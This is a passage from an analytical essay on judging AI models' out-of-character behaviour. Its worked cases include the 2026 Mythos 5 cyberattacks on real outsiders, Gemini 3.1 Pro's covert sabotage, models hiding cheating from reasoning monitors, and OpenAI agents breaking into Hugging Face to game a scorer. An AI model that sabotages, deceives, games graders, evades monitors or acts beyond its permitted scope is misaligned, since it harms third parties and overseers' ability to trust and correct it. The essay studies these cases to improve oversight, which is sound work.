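In an OpenAI model part-way through reinforcement learning and without safety training, the gap grew as training went on. The same method worked for honesty. A late version of the model was much more likely to keep a promise to its supervisor when it believed graders rewarded honesty than when it believed they rewarded finishing the task. Honest answers on such a test would therefore be poor evidence of how it would act when it thought nobody was grading honesty. The team also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat.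 Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, which cheated less, differed far less from the original. Heavy cheating seems to go with a broader tendency to do what the model thinks graders reward, which gives some support to the view Cawley reports.

Apollo Research (2026) expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect as models become more capable, because they should get better at concealing it. Anthropic also concedes that it is still difficult to identify the most concerning behaviours before release.

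### Which features should move the odds

How much a departure should worry overseers depends on what they find when they look further. Suppose they think there is a 45% chance that it was a random error, a 45% chance that it had a local cause, such as a misleading instruction, and a 10% chance that it came from a broad objective. Suppose also that the departure would recur in 1% of identical reruns if it was a random error, and in 60% if it had either of the other causes. In unrelated tasks, a system with the broad objective would depart 20% of the time, and any other system would do so 1% of the time.

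Suppose overseers rerun the case five times and see the departure three times. This nearly rules out random error, but the probability of a broad objective rises only from 10% to 18%, because a local cause would make the repeats equally likely. If they then try one unrelated task and the system departs there too, the probability jumps to 82%. If they instead see ten clean runs on unrelated tasks, it drops to about 3%, provided that the system did not take those tasks for tests. The numbers are invented, but they show why overseers should not spend all their effort reproducing the original incident.

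| Feature of the departure | What it mainly counts against | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats in identical runs | Random error | Strong, though rare tendencies need many more than five or 20 runs |
| Survives a clearer statement of the rule | Misreading | Moderate, since wording changes cheating a great deal and sometimes in the wrong direction |
| Appears in unrelated tasks | A local cause | Strong for models that researchers trained to misbehave, weak for released models |
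| Comes with planned concealment | Error and honest misreading | Suggestive, from a few models in scenarios built to provoke it |

When overseers reword a prompt to make a rule clearer, they should avoid also hinting that somebody is measuring the model's behaviour. If such a hint alone stops the misconduct, they should become more suspicious of the model's clean record elsewhere.

Concealment needs similar care. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a fictional research project that it had objected to. It replaced a file so that the planned training would have no effect, reported success, and admitted what it had done only under direct questioning. Its reasoning had included a plan to "intervene subtly" because open resistance would alert the team, so the sabotage was not a random error. Covert sabotage occurred in 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs, one of Kimi K2.6's 20, and none of the other ten models'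 200. Nine of the other models openly overrode the team in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, so concealment distinguished between models much better than disobedience did.

Lynch and colleagues also found Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaging its work in other settings, including as a cybersecurity agent, so in this case concealment occurred alongside sabotage across tasks. But they had refined the original scenario partly on that model, and they warn that other models' low rates may only mean that nobody has found a scenario that elicits sabotage from them. Even zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

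A model's denial after it misbehaves is weaker evidence than a plan to hide the misbehavior. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A denial does little to distinguish between models if most of them make one. A model may also describe its own conduct inaccurately, as Grok did.

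Overseers also should not be reassured by the absence of concealment. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor found cheating in its reasoning. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Peralice nearly missed some of Fable 5.2's cheating because the model's description of its solutions did not match its code, and the automatic graders at first appeared to be wrong. If a developer trained a model against the same monitor it used to catch misconduct, a departure that overseers see may be one of the few that training failed to hide.

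## A close investigation: Mythos 5 and the July 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, investigators applied most of these tests to one model. That June, Anthropic (2026) had rated the alignment risk of its new model, Claude Mythos 5, as "very low". Alignment risk is roughly the danger that a model will act against people's intentions. By the end of July, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had each found that Mythos 5 had acted against real people or systems during cybersecurity tests while stating that they were simulated. This may have been a misreading, in which the model simply mistook real targets for practice ones. But if it would have gone ahead knowing they were real, the mistake explains little, and overseers should worry about its objectives.

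### Two sets of incidents

Both organisations were running capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise across seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In ten runs, an agent used this access to act against people and organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 actions came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

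In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Faulty instructions can't fully explain the agent's behavior. In some runs they led it to think the exercise had no permitted solution, but it behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

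Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes separate incidents with three models, in tests built by an outside company. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Early in the run it had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then decided that this internet was not real.

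### Editing what the model knows

AISI's investigators reran the most serious attack with altered information. A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so during a long task it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They first replaced words such as "personas", which wrongly suggested that real people were part of the exercise. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. One stated that the attack would have consequences for real people, and another that the maintainer was not an authorised target.

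The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. In some runs, they let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated the outside world's responses, so the model couldn't harm anyone. In others, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

The two main explanations predict different results. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, its actions should change at about the same point as its answers. If it was determined to finish the task, its answers might change while its actions stayed the same.

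After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its actions did not change. With all 16 edits in place, it prepared, attempted or completed an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

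Six of the seven models the researchers compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in the others.

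The models explicitly considered harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In some runs, it may be roughly true that they knew they were doing harm and did not care. But a direct question about harm makes a model consider it, and the task alone may not. Part of the gap between the models' answers and their actions could therefore come from failing to consider harm during the task, which is a serious fault in an agent but a different one from knowingly disregarding harm.

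The edited summaries were also inconsistent. The edits marked the maintainer as out of bounds, but the summaries still contained Mythos 5's ranked list of next steps, including further steps against the maintainer. And every run began partway through an attack, so the other models were continuing a plan that Mythos 5 had made. The experiment is good evidence about whether a model will abandon a harmful plan, but weaker evidence about whether it would have devised one.

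### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning resembled the motivated reasoning that survey researchers have found in people. Concluding that the maintainer was simulated allowed the model to continue its task, and it defended that conclusion with bad arguments.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid. The most common, found in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI agent planted for the exercise. Plenty of human programmers use such files, so this one should not have changed Mythos 5's estimate. Some arguments were circular, such as that the exercise must have a solution, so this route must be it, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. In a few answers, Mythos 5 treated agreement between independent sources about dates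 as a sign of a well-made simulation, although such consistency is evidence that the internet is real.

Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers also point out that every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real. A model that reached the wrong answer for any reason would have had to support it with poor arguments, while a model that reached the right one had good arguments available.

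The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is better evidence, because its stated view moved in the opposite direction from most of the new information it saw. In the runs with 16 edits, the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had spent on the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it finish. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during those runs, but not its reasoning. It judged that the new information counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, in favour in one, and neither way in six.

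Anthropic found the same pattern, which it calls biased reasoning, in its own Mythos 5 incident. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such a sign in only 1% of its actions. In 72%, it described the information as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address whether the system was real.

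Part of this difference could be reasonable, because the prompt had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies saw the information without that context. Suppose the model trusted the prompt and started out 95% sure that it was in a simulation, then saw ten independent signs that were each twice as likely on the real internet. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should have fallen to about 2%. A very realistic simulation might produce all ten signs together, in which case they would count for less. But Mythos 5 hardly reduced its confidence, and it never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

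Motivated reasoning complicates the four explanations because one can cause another. A standing objective, here finishing the task, can cause the misreading that then seems to excuse the departure. Overseers who find a sincere-looking false belief in a model's reasoning should therefore ask how the model came to hold it before they restore their trust. An automated monitor can also take such a belief at face value. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

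### A hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one transcript. They ran eight models on them, two to six times per scenario. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded how far the model went towards attacking somebody outside the exercise and, when it stopped short, the explanation it gave in its reasoning.

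Anthropic built its own similar replication, in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Main reason for stopping short (AISI) | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
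| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | Not reported |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Not reported |

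Mythos 5 had a far higher rate than the other models in both tests, but the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ greatly between the tests. AISI counted only the last stage of one kind of attack, while Anthropic counted several kinds of harmful action, some of which come earlier. Anthropic also designed its simulation to actively draw out misconduct, and warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Neither set of percentages estimates how often these models would do such things at work.

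The reasons for stopping matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable successor with the same attitude would meet fewer obstacles and might attack more often, which could partly explain why OpenAI's later models did. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it ran out of room for text before the exercise ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

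Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the analysis with edited summaries because it recognised the simulation too often. In the 100 scenarios, it correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Its attack rate of 32% could therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet, but the attacks still went beyond its instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which first reported the attacks, noted that the model made them more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

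In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its alignment. The newer Claude models, which attacked much less, considered this far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising this kind of test.

### Anthropic changes its reading

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured by the third incident, in which an internal research model realised its target was real and stopped by itself.

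By September, Anthropic had withdrawn the first of these judgements and greatly weakened the second. It now thought that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. This revision is easier to believe because it was unwelcome to Anthropic. It found faults in the company's own product, whereas an operational failure was partly the fault of an outside contractor.

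The company had also found that its first review, of 141,006 runs, had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding any further incidents as severe. This is good evidence that break-ins of this kind were rare, but much weaker evidence about recklessness in general, since a model in a closed environment can be reckless without reaching the internet.

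Anthropic tested Mythos 5 by restarting the incident at particular points with edited evidence. Adding signs of the real internet just before the model committed to publishing the package raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share of runs in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet made it give up the original plan in every run, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of them.

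When a reminder about which systems were in scope was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs. If it had taken three further turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It helps explain AISI's results, because a direct question about harm comes at the end of the text, where a warning is most effective, while the edits to the summary are further back.

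When investigators got Mythos 5 to admit that it might be causing real harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that the target was real, then lowered the estimate to 2% or less when investigators asked why it was going ahead.

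Overseers can call this reckless without deciding what the model believed. If attacking a real company does 1,000 times as much harm as solving the exercise does good, the attack is justified only if the chance that the company is real is below 0.1%. Mythos 5 went ahead even though it estimated that chance at 5%. A model that sincerely held the same beliefs but had a proper concern for harm would have stopped, or at least checked.

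### The other models in the same trap

The other incidents began in much the same way but had partly different causes. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which Opus 4.7 touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A note from the operator cut the share to zero. Opus 4.7 had misread its authority, but it was also careless, since it hardly ever asked whether it had permission.

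The internal research model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, turned out to be mostly luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the same point, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. A single good act, like a single bad one, may be a poor guide to a system's usual behaviour, so overseers should rerun both. But when Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model give up an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but a software fault prevented it.

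These two cases suggest that having no way to quit contributed to the misconduct. They are also evidence that the models didn't want to attack anyone. An agent that takes the first chance to quit is trying to finish or get out of its task, and has no evident interest in the victims.

The edited reruns make it possible to say which explanations of Mythos 5's conduct survive:

| What the investigators did | What Mythos 5 did | What this counts against |
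|---|---|---|
| Resumed the task many times | Went ahead in all 25 runs with 16 edits | Random error |
| Removed misleading words from its notes | Went ahead anyway | A change caused by those words |
| Added evidence that the target was real | Changed its statements but not its actions | A simple misreading |
| Prohibited the attack, or stated outright that the host was real | Usually or always dropped the original plan | An objective that overrides every instruction |
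| Gave it programming work with no hacking | Tried to cross a boundary in 59% of runs | A cause peculiar to hacking exercises |

Random error is the only one of the four explanations that the experiments rule out almost completely. A change in the model's weights is not needed to explain the behaviour, since the same weights produced it repeatedly, but the model did drift during a single run. In Anthropic's incident, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers soon after it chose its plan, and in hardly any by the time it published the package. This leaves a strong tendency to finish the task, together with a misreading that this tendency helped to produce and sustain.

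### How narrow was it?

AISI and Anthropic agree on most of this. They also agree that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models and that its bad reasoning served its assigned task, but they disagree about how far to generalise.

Anthropic calls the misconduct in its incidents serious but narrow. The models pursued only the exercise, did not coordinate with other agents and did not hide what they had done. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack and further safeguards are in place. One of its replications supports this view. In a simplified version of the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, neither Mythos 5 nor any other production model that Anthropic tested carried out the attack, while a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

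AISI's incident fits the description less well, and the September assessment did not cover it. After someone publicly challenged the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and that later agents had found and used the accounts it left behind. The agents were still only trying to complete the exercise, which is as narrow a goal as in Anthropic's cases, but they would do a wider range of things to reach it.

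Anthropic's tests outside cybersecurity are another reason to qualify the claim "unlikely in ordinary use." In software engineering and data tasks that an agent could not complete without crossing the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Ordinary programmers do give agents impossible tasks, though Anthropic does not know how often. The claim is therefore better supported for attacks on outsiders than for ignoring limits in general.

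The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem with the supply of tests rather than four separate model failures. One contractor had built all the environments, and if they had been properly closed, nobody outside would have been harmed. This explains how the models reached real systems, but not why some were much more likely than others to attack them. AISI's agents also behaved similarly in an environment the contractor had not built.

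### Why the newer models did better

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents a disagreement over whether later models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. The disagreement is partly about confidence, since Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't rule out the second explanation.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that training affected the model's biased reasoning. While developing Mythos 5, it trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company later trained a half-trained copy of the model on a wider range of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell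 from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. However, the comparison used only 12 scenarios, all simulated, and as with the other evidence, the model may have recognized that it was being tested.

Less biased reasoning may not fully explain the difference in conduct either. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored worse than Mythos 5 on biased reasoning, yet they took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs in Anthropic's replication. Mythos 5 may have been more persistent, or more able to carry out actions it had justified to itself.

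It is also unclear where the biased reasoning came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which did have access, found that mild forms of the behaviour did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on. This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, but perhaps not against the possibility that training rewarded the rarer, severe form. Anthropic also suggests that, because so much of their training takes place in simulations, models may assume they are in one when they are unsure.

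An experiment could distinguish this habit from motivated reasoning. Researchers could give Mythos 5 the same ambiguous evidence in a task that it is allowed to complete only if its surroundings are real. If it still concluded that they were simulated, the cause would be habit. If it instead concluded that they were real, it would be choosing its beliefs to suit the task.

Anthropic and AISI also disagree about how to treat misconduct by a model that correctly says it is in a simulation. Anthropic hesitates to generalise from such cases, while Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating them as important evidence. For Mythos 5, the record supports AISI's position. The model called its surroundings simulated both when they were and when they were not, so overseers can learn little from that statement about which harmful actions it would take only in a simulation.

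## What large-scale monitoring and disclosure show

Investigators could rerun Mythos 5's attack many times, but those reruns don't measure how often models do such things in ordinary work. For that, overseers need a base rate, which is the number of times comparable systems acted out of character divided by the number of times they could have.

The base rate matters because it is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose an agent deletes a file without permission, and its overseers think an agent with bad objectives would do this in one month out of 25. If sound agents do it in one month out of 50, the likelihood ratio is only 2. If sound agents do it in one month out of 5,000, the ratio is 200. The deletion looks the same in both cases, and investigating it more closely would not tell the overseers which figure is right.

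Developers hold most of the records needed to calculate such rates, so outsiders have to rely on what users post and what developers choose to disclose.

### Incidents that users posted online

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collected incidents from the social network X. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals but also counts "scheming-related" conduct, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

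The search covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. It returned about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded the obviously irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot for which a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one. In unclear cases, the model was instructed to "default to mundane error". 895 posts scored at least 5, and they described 698 separate incidents.

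Most of the 698 incidents were modest, with 516 scoring exactly 5, one scoring 8 and none scoring 9. In the one that scored 8, an agent offered code to a widely used programming library and, when the maintainer rejected it, published a blog post shaming him. In another incident, an agent failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked and pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. In some of the most harmful cases, the agent's intent was least clear. Google's coding agent Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, erased a whole drive, including years of photographs. This looks more like a misreading of the request than a plan.

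Even an accurate scorer can produce a misleading count when real incidents are so rare. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one post in 500, it would produce about 365 false reports, or two-fifths of the 895. In the researchers' check of 52 posts, its scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that sample is far too small to reveal an error rate of one in 500.

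The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so a general increase in talk about scheming doesn't explain the rise. Greater use of agents might, since several popular agentic products came out during those months. If people gave agents five times as much work, the rate of incidents per task could have stayed the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate greater use from a higher rate per task, because they don't know how many interactions occurred without incident.

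### When "mundane error" stops being the safe assumption

Treating ambiguous incidents as mundane errors is sensible for a count that has to persuade sceptics, but overseers should not believe that all of them are. If 100 ambiguous incidents each have a 20% chance of reflecting bad objectives, the rule counts none of them, although about 20 probably do.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also argue that error will become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models improve. A weak model that deletes the wrong files may have failed to understand or remember what the user wanted, but this is less likely for a model that reliably follows much harder instructions. Suppose that, among models without bad objectives, a weak one makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 tasks and a strong one makes it once in 100,000. If models with bad objectives do the same thing once in 1,000 tasks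 whatever their ability, the likelihood ratio in favour of bad objectives rises from 1 for a weak model to 100 for a strong one.

The argument holds for errors that come from a lack of ability, but capable models can also make mistakes because they were given ambiguous instructions or false information, as when Mythos 5 was misinformed about its internet access. People also give stronger models harder tasks, so mistakes may not become rarer as quickly as ability grows. And a strong model with bad objectives may be better at avoiding visible departures, in which case the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio both fall and the ratio might hardly change.

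It works best for simple, explicit instructions. In one of the 698 incidents, an agent kept deleting or archiving a user's emails after several commands to stop. That could be a plain malfunction in a weak model, but if the model handles long and complicated instructions well, overseers should need specific evidence of a malfunction before accepting that explanation.

### What OpenAI reports about its own models

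After outsiders disclosed an incident involving its agents, OpenAI announced that it would set rules for disclosure. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not made the episode public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the agents' wiki posts do not clearly qualify as either.

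OpenAI's framework, published on 16 September, covers cases of misalignment such as new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with each other or evade oversight (ABC News, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). Any employee can flag a suspected case (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Safety and alignment teams then decide whether it is ready for disclosure, needs a minor investigation or needs a larger one. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will mostly concern complex cases involving third parties, take longer.

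The company released six reports at the same time:

| Models involved | What they did |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model related to Astra | Wrote instructions to itself, in 27 summaries of its own work, that included ignoring its developer's messages |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, during training | Tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data |
| One model looking for company earnings | Searched for other people's leaked credentials, then made the figures up |
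| Models on two occasions, in October and January | Put task files on public websites without asking the user |
| Models in separate training runs | Exchanged requests and answers through an internal OpenAI system |
| A team of agents | Shared a workbook through public websites, although their instructions restricted them to local files |

OpenAI found all six cases during training or evaluation, so they are weak evidence of how often its models do such things for customers. They are still useful examples of what can happen. One model invented a figure after failing to get the real one, so an overseer who sees an agent invent a figure can check what the agent had tried beforehand.

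Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the framework was a step in the right direction but remained "internal and voluntary". OpenAI alone decides which cases qualify and which track each one follows, which sets the deadline. Employees who think it has wrongly withheld a case can appeal to the company's own senior leadership. The slowest track covers the cases in which outsiders have the most at stake. Some delay there is reasonable, because publishing a weakness before the victim has fixed it could invite another attack.

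OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure when the importance of a case is uncertain. Outsiders could begin to check this if OpenAI also published the number of cases that employees had flagged. Without that number, they can't tell whether six reports cover nearly all the flagged cases or only a small fraction.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI gave outsiders much more access after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written to themselves and each other. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased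 research model that OpenAI called highly persistent.

The agents were taking a hacking test in which 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, though its designers had not intended this. Those with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and the attack grew out of that search. The investigators had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

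| Motive that the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, getting past the scorer seemed to be the main motive. Within hours of first communicating, the agents had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they thought the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems partly to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

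This false belief does not excuse the attack in the way that Mythos 5's belief about a simulation might have. In the transcripts they sampled, the investigators found that agents often described what they were doing as unintended, and found none that took the attack for part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Overseers who run large groups of agents therefore shouldn't count on a few well-behaved ones to raise the alarm.

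A strong tendency to pursue a passing score explains most of this, but probably not all of it. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate in certain settings might have contributed, a possibility the investigation did not examine.

The motives are the least certain part of the findings. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and copies of it made up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they did not have time to check its labels carefully. A result of 97 out of 100 would hold up even if many labels were wrong, but the ranking of the less common motives might not.

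The incident also shows how much a rate depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a few per cent of them at most. But of the 533 agents that were active when the attack began and had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly joined. The second figure is the better guide to what such agents do when others invite them, because the first includes agents that never saw an invitation.

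OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, which ended on 13 July. This excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, and intrusions into OpenAI's own systems that continued after that date. The investigation also did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. Overseers would want to know all three before deciding how far to trust the model's successors. METR was satisfied that OpenAI had removed nothing important from the report without saying so. It also disclosed that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum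 LessWrong, blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggests that the law should require access after sufficiently serious incidents.

### The tip that nobody noticed

Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 that, during evaluations and internal use, Claude had run commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access restriction, and got around the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases significantly less severe than the break-ins by Mythos 5 and the other models. It did not name the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so others will find it harder to check that judgement. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case besides the Philadelphia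 tip in which Claude submitted forms to a government site that it should have left unsubmitted.

The Philadelphia tip is the best evidence of how long an out-of-character act can take to come to light. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. Anthropic itself did not find the tip for about the first ten weeks, so a strict deadline for reporting known incidents would have shortened only the last part of the delay.

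The police learned of the tip only from Anthropic. If the company had not looked, or had not reported what it found, the incident would probably never have appeared in any statistics.

Slow detection also makes the most recent part of a record look better than it is. If overseers typically take ten weeks to find a departure, then the absence of known departures in the past ten weeks is only weak evidence that the system behaved as expected. This matters because recent behaviour should count the most when a system may have changed.

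### What a clean record is worth when detection is poor

People can report only the departures they notice, and some are much harder to notice than others. In incidents supplied by users, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model whose stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning, possibly because users would rarely be able to tell. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi discusses models that escaped their test environments to notify people of finished work, and points out that models may also escape for other reasons, "except we do not find out about those incidents". The users who supplied incidents to Shaffer Shane and colleagues were also disproportionately technical people who post on X, and many professionals cannot share transcripts from work.

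More careful monitoring also finds more departures from expected behavior. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic found the fourth break-in only after it widened its search. A careful company can therefore look worse than a careless one. A company that detects half of its systems' 100 departures can report 50, while a company that detects a tenth of 200 can report only 20.

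To see how detection affects trust, suppose a system has a 10% chance of being untrustworthy. An untrustworthy system acts out of character once in 1,000 runs on average, and a trustworthy one never does. After 3,000 runs, the overseers have noticed no out-of-character behavior.

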